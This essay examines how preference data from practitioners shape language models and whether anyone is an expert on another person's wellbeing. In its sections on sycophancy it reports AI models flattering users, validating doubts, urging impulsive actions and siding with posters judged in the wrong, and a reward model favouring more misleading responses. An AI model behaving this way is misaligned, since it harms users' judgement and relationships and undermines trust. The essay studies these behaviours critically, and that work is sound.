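# Wellbeing expertise and expert disagreement in preference data for language models

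## How preference data shape a model, and why practitioners are asked

Preference data record which of two or more responses from a language model a person judged better. Developers use them to further train a model that has already learned from a very large body of text how writing usually continues. They use this method because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question. However, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* that people can often recognise a good answer.

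The people who judge a model's responses are called raters. Many are crowd workers or users who press a thumbs-up button. Such raters may be good enough for arithmetic questions, since they can check the answers. But people now also talk to models about their marriages, panic attacks and quarrels at work, and for these conversations developers have begun to ask psychiatrists, psychologists, counsellors, social workers and chaplains which response is better. Here, "practitioner" means anyone whose work is to help people feel or live better, licensed or not. Developers hope practitioners can judge wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing consists of, but on most views it is broader than mental health, and a pleasant conversation doesn't necessarily add to it.

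### From a choice to a score

The developer gives the model a prompt, and the model writes two responses. A rater reads both and marks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score that is higher the more likely raters would be to choose it. The first model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the first model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

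Commercial models can be trained on several reward signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of signals for whether answers are correct, are safe, follow the company's written rules for model behaviour and please users. Someone has to decide how much each signal counts, and that decision shapes the finished model.

The usual link between choices and scores is a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Write rA for the score of response A and rB for the score of response B. Then

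P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

If a reward model gives responses A and B equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A's score is higher by 1, and to 0.88 if it is higher by 2. Adding ten to both scores changes none of these predictions, because only the difference matters. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison with other scores, and a reward model can rank one bad response above another without any sign that both are bad.

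Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, applied this to replies to counselling clients. They added a layer that outputs one number to each of two small language models, then trained each model to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice. A pair adds almost nothing to this loss when the chosen response already scores much higher than the rejected one. If the rejected response scores much higher, the loss is large and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

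Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the language model as a reference and trains another copy directly on the recorded choices. Training makes the chosen response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the reference. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but a response's score is now the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference, multiplied by a constant, β, that the developer sets.

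Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO, and its replies beat those of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, in 72.9% of comparisons. A variant of the method, in which the model writes fresh responses during training and a reward model picks out the best and worst, raised that to 87.0%. When the researchers held replies to a similar length, the figures fell to 49.3% and 77.0%. GPT-4o had produced the training labels by scoring responses against principles that the researchers drew up with experts in social work and psychiatry, and it also judged the final comparison. The results are therefore weak evidence about counselling, but rather good evidence that preference data can move a model far towards whatever the labels favour, possibly including length.

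### A message to a sister

Suppose a user tells a model that she has decided to stop speaking to her sister and wants help with the message. In response A, the model writes the message, while in response B it first asks what happened. Ten practitioners read both, and six prefer A while four prefer B.

Both sides are reasonable. The woman has made up her mind and asked for specific help, but such a message is hard to take back, and the model has no information about the quarrel.

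Suppose the developer puts all ten choices into the data. The formula fits them best when the probability of choosing A is 0.6. Setting 0.6 equal to 1/(1 + exp(-d)), where d is A's lead, gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. This small lead seems a fair record of what the ten practitioners thought.

If the developer keeps only the majority's label for each pair, as many datasets do, this pair is recorded as "A won". Its loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability of A, which is 0.51 at a lead of 0.41, 0.13 at a lead of 2, and 0.02 at a lead of 4. The loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so no finite lead minimizes it. In practice, other pairs in the data and the end of the training run will limit the lead, but the model is trained on this pair exactly as if all ten practitioners had chosen A. If the data included all ten choices, a lead of 4 would fit them badly. The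 average loss would rise from 0.67 at a lead of 0.41 to 1.62 at a lead of 4, because each of the four choices of B would add a large loss.

A trained model will not necessarily reproduce the split, even if it was recorded faithfully. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1. At that setting, a score gap of ln(1.5) multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that had been equally likely to write A and B would, if it fitted this one pair exactly, write B about once in every 59 times that it wrote either. This figure is an idealisation, because real training fits thousands of pairs at once and none of them exactly. Still, a mild majority among raters can lead to nearly uniform responses for users.

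### The case for asking practitioners

Why should anyone want the choices of practitioners in the data, and not those of users or crowd workers? The reasoning behind the practice seems to be this:

1. Models learn what raters or users like at the time.
2. What people like at the time can differ from what is good for them.
3. Practitioners know better what is good for people.
4. That knowledge can be captured in preference data.

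If all four are true, a developer who wants a model to be good for people has a strong reason to train it on practitioners' preferences. OpenAI, for example, has since recruited clinicians to judge its models' responses.

It is possible to accept some of these premises without the rest. Someone who grants that liking is a poor guide, but doubts that practitioners are a better one, might want developers to measure how people fare afterwards and train on that. Someone else might trust a good counsellor completely and still doubt that a dataset can capture her skill, since she works with a person face to face over months and a rater gets a screen of text. Jafari and colleagues describe the belief that human judgements, suitably aggregated, are a valid signal as an assumption that the whole family of methods shares and researchers rarely test. The sister case already poses a problem for that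 assumption. If practitioners know which response is better for her, then either six of these ten or four of them are wrong. Or perhaps the question has no single answer, in which case it is unclear what knowledge the label "A won" could have captured.

The first premise is close to a description of how models learn, which is mostly a matter of engineering. The claim that what people like can differ from what is good for them is about people, and it needs evidence.

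### When people like what is bad for them

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among the changes in the update was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two posts on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

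Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model in a live comparison appeared to like it. But some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

This episode supports only part of the argument. It shows that a signal based on what users like, given enough weight, can help produce a model that its own developer considers bad for people. But the testers were experienced model designers, not practitioners, so their better judgement is no evidence that practitioners share it. OpenAI also did not separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes, which included new uses of memory, and the posts don't report any measure of how users' lives went during those few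 days.

Showing harm to users' judgement requires an experiment. The best known is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first showed that flattery is common, with eleven models affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

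Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In the most lifelike one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. If a developer had used those ratings as preference data, they would have favoured the version that made people surer of themselves and less willing to make peace.

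According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compared flattery with condemnation, and some of the difference may have come from the condemnation. The researchers acknowledge that they lacked a neutral condition, in part because participants often took neutral replies as approval. It is also hard to know whether an apology was due when only one party has described the conflict. If the sister had been cruel for twenty years, being less eager to repair the relationship might have been good for the woman.

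Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including two of the same researchers, added the neutral model and ran a longer study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 people either had regular conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had none. The conversations were about questionable actions the user had taken or was considering, such as ending a friendship, similar to the sister case. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect was small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. They found no difference in how good or bad people felt in general. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic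 model, compared with a neutral one, did not lead users to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These findings don't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who asked about different things, but they suggest that flattery alone is less harmful than the earlier results would suggest.

People's liking for the sycophantic version, however, largely persisted. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels and picked one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it had understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

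Both sets of experiments used a model from 2024 and switched flattery on or off by instruction, so they measure how flattery affects people but not how common it is in current products. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for those that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those that the researchers' classifier flagged as moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average.

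One detail in that study bears on the sister case directly. Sharma and colleagues found about fifty instances of users who had sent messages that the model drafted or coached, to partners, exes and relatives, and many of these users regretted it at once. "It wasn't me" was a typical remark. Where conversations contained signs of such actions, thumbs-up rates fell well below average. Where users had instead come to believe something false with the model's encouragement, and mostly still believed it, the rates stayed above average. People mark a response down, it seems, once they have found out that it hurt them. A preference record made at the moment of reading comes too early for that, and in some cases no moment would be late enough. (The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response, so this is suggestive and no more.)

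Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that its developer had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It still sometimes scored a response higher when that response had more potential to mislead the user or displace their judgement.

This evidence reasonably supports the second premise. What people like differs from what is good for them, at least sometimes and at least for advice about other people. How much harm this does over months is still unclear, though the one three-week trial suggests that the effect per person is small. People do seem to act on the advice they hear. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20 minutes of conversation.

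### The charge of paternalism

Many people will be uneasy about training a model on this practitioner's preference. The woman asked for a message, and the practitioner would rather the model asked her a question first. But she is an adult who has known her sister all her life, and the practitioner has met neither of them. Training on that preference interferes, for her own good, with what she wants, which philosophers call paternalism. A paternalistic default affects everyone who uses the product, whereas a paternalistic counsellor affects a few dozen clients.

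Sharma and colleagues worry about users who defer too much, but some of their claims support this objection. They hold that each person has to discover her own values, and that a system that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering her, even if the intention is good. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) adds testimony for the objection from some ChatGPT users, who describe constant validation as real support in hard times. Others in the study worry that it lets people feel justified in cutting off relationships.

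The objection is weaker in the sister case than it first looks, because Response B leaves the decision to the user. It asks one question, and she can answer it or tell the model to write the message anyway. The objection would be stronger against a model that refused, or that kept steering her back towards reconciliation. Six of the ten practitioners also preferred Response A, which does as she asks. Whether practitioners' preferences would make a model more paternalistic depends on what they prefer, and they may not all favour intervention.

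A more general reply is that every available option brings in standards other than the woman's own. If crowd workers rate the responses, she gets a model shaped by their tastes and by the developer's instructions to them. If the developer trains on clicks and return visits, she gets a model fitted to what other people clicked on and came back for. In either case the developer has chosen the signals and set their weights. OpenAI conceded after the April episode that interpreting user feedback correctly was its responsibility, and that a single default could not suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

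Letting each user choose would meet part of the objection, and OpenAI promised several default personalities and more control over the model's behaviour. But in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people chose after a short trial of each version, and the majority took the flattering one because they felt understood. Letting people choose this way makes momentary liking the standard again. A firm anti-paternalist can accept this and say that respect for people includes respect for such choices, a position no experiment can refute.

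The fact that everybody imposes some standard answers the complaint that practitioners' data are uniquely meddlesome, but it gives practitioners no authority that a crowd worker or a product manager lacks. To have that authority, a practitioner must know something about what helps people that the others don't, and that the woman writing to her sister might later be glad of. Without such knowledge, a psychologist's vote for B carries no more weight than any other preference among the ten.

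## What wellbeing is, and who could be an expert on it

One of the four practitioners who preferred Response B might defend her choice by saying that a life with a sister in it is a better life. Or she might say that people who cut off a sibling usually regret it, or that this woman, judging by how she writes, hasn't really made up her mind. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and someone could be an authority on one of them and have no special knowledge of the others. The first claim depends on what wellbeing is, which philosophers have argued about since Plato.

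### Three accounts of wellbeing

In philosophy, a person's wellbeing is whatever is good for her in itself, not just as a means to something else, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Money, for example, is good for her only because of what it brings. Most theories of wellbeing fall into three groups.

Hedonists say wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Pleasure here covers any experience that feels good, including relief and contentment, and the hedonist Jeremy Bentham measured it by how long it lasts and how intense it is. The standard objection comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that would give you whatever experiences you liked for the rest of your life. You could believe you were writing a great novel and never find out that you weren't. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in. If he was right, something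 matters to us besides how life feels. Hedonists can reply that people who care about real novels and real friends generally end up with more pleasure than people who chase pleasure directly. We would then have good hedonist reasons to dislike the machine, so our dislike would be only weak evidence against hedonism.

Desire theorists say that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This explains what is wrong with the machine, since someone who wants to write a novel, and not just to feel as if she had, doesn't get what she wants there. But what people want at a given moment can be terrible for them. The encyclopedia's example is a boy who is so furious with his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub that he holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole,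 and consider what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. The facts matter, for example, when an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood is offered a life outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay, but he doesn't know what the other lives are like, and one of them might suit him better.

The best-known objection to this informed-desire account is John Rawls's grass-counter. Rawls imagines a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her, provided she really is informed and doesn't suffer from a neurosis. Others think the account has things the wrong way round, because we want friends on the grounds that friendship is good, and our wanting it isn't what makes it good.

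Objective list theorists agree with this last point. They hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good even for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Critics usually call this élitist, because a philosopher seems to be telling the grass-counter what is good for her against her own firm opinion. Some theorists compromise and say that these things benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. Others add autonomy to the list, meaning that she lives by her own informed choices, so overriding her wishes makes her life worse in one way. Objective list theorists can also accept the complaint and answer that an élitist theory might still be true.

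### What each account implies for the sister case

For a hedonist, the better response leaves the woman with more pleasure and less pain over the rest of her life. Her annoyance at being asked what happened lasts a few seconds, so it hardly counts. It matters much more whether ending contact would bring her years of peace or years of missing her sister, and a rater can't tell which from the prompt. The sister's feelings count only through their effect on the woman, because the topic is what is good for the woman. A practitioner who prefers Response B because the sister deserves a hearing may be right, but she is making a moral judgement, not one about the woman's wellbeing.

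If wellbeing were the satisfaction of present desires, Response A would clearly be better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, desire theories are dominant today because of economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which they could infer from people's choices. Developers who train chatbots on users' clicks, such as thumbs-ups, also infer preferences from choices, and they come close to assuming that satisfying present desires is what wellbeing is.

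Preference data from practitioners record what one person would choose for another. None of the three accounts defines a woman's good as the satisfaction of a stranger's preferences about her. A practitioner's choice is therefore at most evidence of what is good for the woman, and it is good evidence only if the practitioner knows something relevant.

On the informed-desire account, it matters whether she would still want to send the message if she knew how her sister would take it and how she herself would feel about it in five years. In the version the encyclopedia sets out, this doesn't license a practitioner to decide for her, because only desires she actually has count. If she would want to make peace were she better informed, but doesn't want to now, a reconciliation engineered by other people would not benefit her until she came to want it. That is a reason to prefer a question, which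 might change her mind, to a refusal, which would only get in her way.

If an objective list includes family ties, they count in favour of a pause before the message goes out. Autonomy, if it is on the list, counts in favour of doing what she asks, although Response B also leaves the decision to her. Practitioners with the same list could weigh these goods differently and split six to four.

A practitioner would therefore need more facts to choose a response under any of the theories. The theory would determine which facts to look for, and the woman's request contains almost none of them.

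### Health and satisfaction

In everyday use "wellbeing" often means health, and many of the people developers consult are experts on mental health. But a person with no disorder can be lonely and bored for decades, and someone who manages bipolar disorder can have a life she wouldn't exchange for another. Nothing in the sister case suggests that the woman is ill. A psychiatrist might spot the occasional user whose quarrel with her family is a sign of illness, but can't tell from knowledge of illness whether the other users should write to their sisters.

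Life satisfaction is a person's own judgment of her life as a whole, which researchers usually collect by questionnaire. It can be high for bad reasons, since the orphan monk might give his life nine out of ten. It also differs from how life feels from moment to moment. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova recalls a debate between psychologists who measured people's feelings and psychologists who asked people to judge their lives. The two approaches gave different results even for how painful a colonoscopy was overall. Alexandrova came to think that the two groups were studying different things, and that the real question was how each relates to wellbeing.

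Satisfaction with a conversation is narrower still, because it covers only a few minutes. A hedonist might conclude from the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues that flattery had done no harm so far, since participants' general mood stayed the same. Someone whose list of goods includes relationships would worry more about participants' lower satisfaction with other people.

### Three kinds of expertise

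The imagined defences of Response B draw on different kinds of expertise. The claim that a life with a sister in it is better requires knowledge of what wellbeing consists in, while the claim that people usually regret cutting off a sibling requires knowledge of its causes. A counsellor who can tell from a few lines that a client is undecided has a skill in helping a particular person, which she may not be able to put into words. Alexandrova, in *What to expect when you are theorising well-being?*, describes a similar variety in what people expect from theories of wellbeing. Some want to know which goods make up wellbeing, some want to know its main causes, and others want help in leading a good life.

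Therapists train mainly for the skill. They work with clients under supervision, and they learn to notice what a client leaves out and to judge when a question would help. Whether training makes them better at this is an empirical question. Therapists also study research on causes, such as trials of treatments, but most don't conduct it. Researchers in psychology and public health know more about causes, but mostly about average effects. Even if a study found that most people who cut off a sibling felt worse a year later, this woman could be an exception, and a good counsellor might see why.

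No agreed qualification makes someone an expert on what wellbeing is, but the other kinds of expertise depend on some view of it. A researcher who studies the causes of wellbeing has to decide what to measure. Suppose that breaking with a difficult relative makes people less anxious but leaves them with fewer close relationships. A researcher who measures anxiety will find that the break helps, while one who counts close relationships will find that it harms, and both can be right about its effects. Alexandrova argues in *Well-being and philosophy of science* that wellbeing researchers have to justify the role that values play in their science, as well as check that their measures work.

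Counsellors can often work without a theory of the good life, by asking clients what they hope to change and helping them towards that. But a rater has no client to ask. When she marks one response as better, she has to decide for herself what "better" means, which is the part of the job her training prepared her for least.

### The doctor's standard and the friend's

There may be no single thing called wellbeing to be an expert on. Alexandrova holds that the word "wellbeing" changes its meaning from one practical setting to another, a view that philosophers call contextualism. She thinks that whether someone is doing well depends on whom we compare them with and why we want to know, so a development economist, a doctor and a good friend use different standards. A doctor may say that a patient is doing well a week after surgery, while a friend who knows about the patient's marriage says that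 she isn't, and both may be right. In an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, Alexandrova says that a responsible definition has to suit the goals of the project that uses it.

If she is right, the split over the sister case may not be a disagreement. Six practitioners could be judging as a friend would and four as a clinician would, all of them correctly. A developer who pooled their choices would be mixing answers to different questions. The developer could tell raters which standard to use, but it isn't clear which one suits a chatbot, because a chatbot is neither a doctor nor a friend, though some users treat it as one or the other.

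Other philosophers disagree with Alexandrova. *Against Contextualism about Prudential Discourse* replies directly to her and to Steve Campbell, who argues that people use several concepts of what is good for someone. Gavran Miloš (2026) also argues against pluralism in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, starting from the capability approach, which holds that a person's wellbeing depends on what she is really able to do and be. The opposite of contextualism is monism, which *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities* defines as the view that at most one theory of wellbeing is true. Some philosophers add that a questionnaire measures wellbeing only if it measures what the true theory describes.

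A monist can explain the doctor and the friend without saying that "wellbeing" changes meaning between them. The doctor is talking about one part of the patient's wellbeing, her health, and the friend about all of it. The practical lesson for a developer is much the same, since raters still need to know whether to judge the part or the whole. But if monism is true and all ten practitioners were judging the whole, some of them were wrong.

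### Whose knowledge counts

If wellbeing is pleasure, the woman is the authority on how she feels now, and a psychologist who studies how feelings change may be the better authority on how she will feel next year. If it is the satisfaction of informed desires, the experts are people who can supply the information she lacks, who might include clinicians who have seen many families break up and people who have broken with a sibling themselves.

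People of the second sort have lived experience, meaning they have been through a difficulty themselves rather than trained to treat it. John Stuart Mill's test for comparing pleasures supports their claim to expertise. He thought some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that we can find out which by asking "competent judges" who have experienced both. By a similar test, someone who has been estranged from a sibling and later reconciled can compare the two conditions, whereas a psychologist from a happy family can't. Some facts about estrangement are also hard to learn without living through it, such as how it feels when a birthday passes without a call.

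Lived experience is narrow. Someone estranged from a sibling knows her own estrangement best, and she may judge it kindly because she has to live with how it turned out. Experience of one difficulty also doesn't transfer to another. Someone who has lived through psychosis knows things about it that her psychiatrist doesn't, but that doesn't make her an expert on quarrels between sisters.

If wellbeing is a list of goods, an expert has to know what belongs on the list, and religious and cultural traditions deserve consideration as sources of that knowledge. Islamic teaching treats keeping up ties with relatives as a duty, for example, and Christian teaching emphasizes forgiveness. An imam or a chaplain may know much better than a therapist what a woman in this position should do according to his tradition. If she shares his faith, his advice may also help her see what she most wants, so a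 desire theorist can take it seriously too. If she doesn't, his list is one contested list among many. A model given only her request can't tell whether she shares his faith.

Philosophers have real expertise on wellbeing, but it falls short of knowing which account of wellbeing is true. They can notice that a rubric (a written list of criteria for rating responses) rewards only how users feel, or that two of its criteria conflict, and they know objections that a psychologist may never have encountered. Alexandrova once planned to let philosophers tell scientists what wellbeing is, but she gave up the plan partly because philosophers have no single theory to offer.

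The wider debate about moral expertise concerns whether anyone can know better than others what is right or good. Much of the difficulty is how an outsider would recognise such a person. When OpenAI wanted help reviewing and communicating mathematical results, as its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes, it could find out who was good at mathematics because mathematicians can check one another's proofs. A claim about the good life can't be checked in a comparable way, because the checker would already have to know what a good life is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that every theory of wellbeing ultimately rests on reflective judgement, though argument can improve that judgement. A philosopher's arguments may therefore persuade a developer, but the developer has little reason to take her word for the conclusion.

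### Is each person the best judge of her own good?

Many people would go further and say that nobody is an expert on another person's good. One way to argue for this is:

1. What is good for a person depends entirely on what she feels and wants.
2. Each person knows better than anyone else what she feels and wants.
3. Whoever knows best the things that a person's good depends on is the best judge of her good.
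4. So each person is the best judge of her own good.

The argument holds even if the woman misreads her own feelings, as long as other people would misread them more. Ten practitioners who know her only from one request almost certainly would.

Objective list theorists reject premise 1, but that won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share their theory. Informed-desire theorists have a more interesting reply. They can agree that a person's good depends on her desires and still reject premise 2, because on their view the desires that matter are those she would have if she knew the facts. The orphan monk knows that he wants to stay, but not what he would want after a year as a gardener. A gardener who used to be a monk may have a better idea of that.

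This reply takes some authority on her own wellbeing away from the woman but doesn't give it to a practitioner. An outsider needs to know the facts she is missing and understand her character well to work out what she would want if she were fully informed. A counsellor who has seen her every week for a year may have both kinds of knowledge, but a rater has neither.

Research on affective forecasting, or how people predict their own feelings, raises another problem for premise 2. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how strongly, and for how long, an event such as a break-up will affect them. The woman might expect lasting relief and find after a few months that she feels much as she did before. A hedonist should therefore trust her report of how she feels now more than her forecast. A researcher who knew how several hundred people had felt a year after breaking with a sibling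 might well forecast better than she could. But even if people misjudge their own future feelings, practitioners may be no better at predicting the feelings of strangers. A therapist who simply imagines herself in the woman's place could make the same mistake.

Premise 3 has a gap that matters more to developers. A person can be the best judge of her own aims and still misjudge how to achieve them. The woman may know that she wants the quarrels to stop without knowing that a message like hers tends to start the worst one yet. So even if premises 1 and 2 are true, other people can know more than she does about causes and be better at helping. The argument counts only against the claim that someone else knows better than she does what her good consists in.

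A developer also chooses a default for everyone who sends a similar request. Self-knowledge doesn't make any of these users an expert on what helps most of them, but a practitioner or researcher could be one. If she knew that a short question causes some irritation but prevents many messages that users would regret, the fact that each user knows herself better would not be an objection. Still, a default that a few experts choose for millions of people is open to a complaint that Alexandrova makes about her own field. In 3:16's *On the Science of Wellbeing*, she warns against saddling wellbeing science with an "undemocratic and simplistic 'social planner' ideology".

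An anti-paternalist can reply that adults have a right to decide for themselves even when others know better. A philosopher can hold a very élitist theory of wellbeing and still oppose all paternalistic interference, and on some interpretations Mill came close to doing so. But anyone who argues this way accepts that there may be experts on other people's good, and is arguing about what those experts may do.

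### OpenAI's Expert Council

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI announced a council on wellbeing. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members' role is to advise, pose questions and help define what healthy interactions with AI should look like. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the eight original members. One of them, Sara Johansen, worked at Stanford to bring clinicians together with developers of mental health technology, according to Stanford HAI's *Sara Johansen*.

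| Member | Work | Kind of expertise, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Young people's social media use and mental health | Causes |
| Mathilde Cerioli | AI and children's cognitive and emotional development | Causes |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Computational research on online technology and mental health | Causes |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Psychology; digital games for mental health | Causes |
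| Sara Johansen | Clinical services that use technology | Helping people |
| David Mohr | Technology to prevent and treat depression and anxiety | Causes |
| Andrew Przybylski | Effects of games and social media | Causes |
| Robert K. Ross | Public health and philanthropy; formerly a paediatrician | Causes, helping people |

The council has strong expertise in how technology affects people, especially young people. For skill in helping individuals, OpenAI relies more on a separate group of mental health clinicians and researchers from its Global Physician Network, who help shape the model's behaviour and test its responses. No member of the council is a philosopher or chaplain by profession, and OpenAI introduced none of them as having lived experience of mental illness. At least six of the eight members made their careers at American institutions.

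These gaps would matter less if the council discussed only what causes wellbeing. But OpenAI reports that some of the council's first discussions were about what wellbeing is, and a career in psychology or public health gives a person no special authority on that question. The company may get philosophical advice elsewhere, although its head of ethics left in August 2026, according to *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* in Tom's Guide.

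By June 2026 OpenAI listed only six members, and Johansen and Przybylski were not among them. Johansen seems to have joined the company she was advising, since *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes a Dr. Sara Johansen as OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy.

The council can advise OpenAI but can't stop it from doing anything. When the company introduced the members, it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It does seem to have listened on some matters. Individual members helped it decide which parental controls to build first, and their comments shaped the tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager may be in distress. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI also credits the council and the physician network with helping on a feature that lets adults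 name a trusted contact. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, and the council's advice doesn't appear to have conflicted with the company's plans on any of these measures.

A harder test began on the day of the announcement, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. He also said that ChatGPT would begin to allow erotica (Dataconomy, 2025). When people objected, he answered that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He was arguing about who gets to decide, and did not claim that erotic chats are good for people.

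In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Members argued that erotica from a chatbot could foster unhealthy emotional dependence, and that minors would get round the protections. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". These are mostly predictions about cause and effect, which is the council's area of expertise. Altman's principle addresses the worry about dependence, at least for those who think adults may take such risks, but not the worry about minors.

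After the council objected, an OpenAI spokesperson was still describing an upcoming release that would produce erotic text but no explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. In late March, the company shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pushback from staff, investors and advisors.

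Another problem was that the software meant to keep minors out had mistaken them for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so if that rate held for all of them, about 12 million would have passed as adults.

The council got the result it wanted about two months after it objected. Employees and investors had also opposed the feature, so an outsider can't tell how much the council contributed, but its unanimous objection alone was not enough to stop the feature. NDTV reported that OpenAI now wants long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit content and emotional attachment before it tries again. Such research could show how many adults become attached to an erotic chatbot and how they feel a year later. If many are attached and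 satisfied, the company will still have to decide whether that is bad for them.

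## Whether training and experience make a practitioner expert

Most practitioners who rate responses would say their main skill is helping particular people. A counsellor with twenty years of practice might read the request about the sister and feel at once that the woman hasn't made up her mind. The counsellor could be right, but a lucky guess would feel the same to her as a skilled judgement, so a developer can learn very little from her confidence.

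### When experience produces good intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the standard account of expert intuition, concludes that reliable intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some cues predict what happens next, and people must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were often excellent.

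Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, because infections have early signs and a nurse soon finds out whether she was right. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick shares have no similar signs to learn from practice, because the price of a share already reflects whatever the public knows about it.

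Practitioners can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Therapy meets the conditions only in part. A therapist sees within seconds whether a question makes a client cry, open up or change the subject, and over thousands of sessions she can learn a lot about the effects of different questions. But the client's life over the next two years depends on jobs, illnesses and relatives she never sees, and she seldom hears how it went. Kahneman and Klein list psychotherapists among the professionals who get ample feedback on some short-term judgements, but whose feedback on long-term failures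 is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They call the result fractionated expertise, where a professional is skilled at some parts of her job and unskilled at others that feel much the same to her.

Practitioners also find it harder to learn from experience when clients leave. Suppose a counsellor encourages twenty clients to phone a relative they have fallen out with. Twelve keep seeing her, and nine of those are glad they phoned. The other eight stop coming, and only one of them is glad. She sees a success rate of 75%, but the rate across all twenty clients is 50%. Some of the ten who are glad might have made peace without her advice, and she can't tell which.

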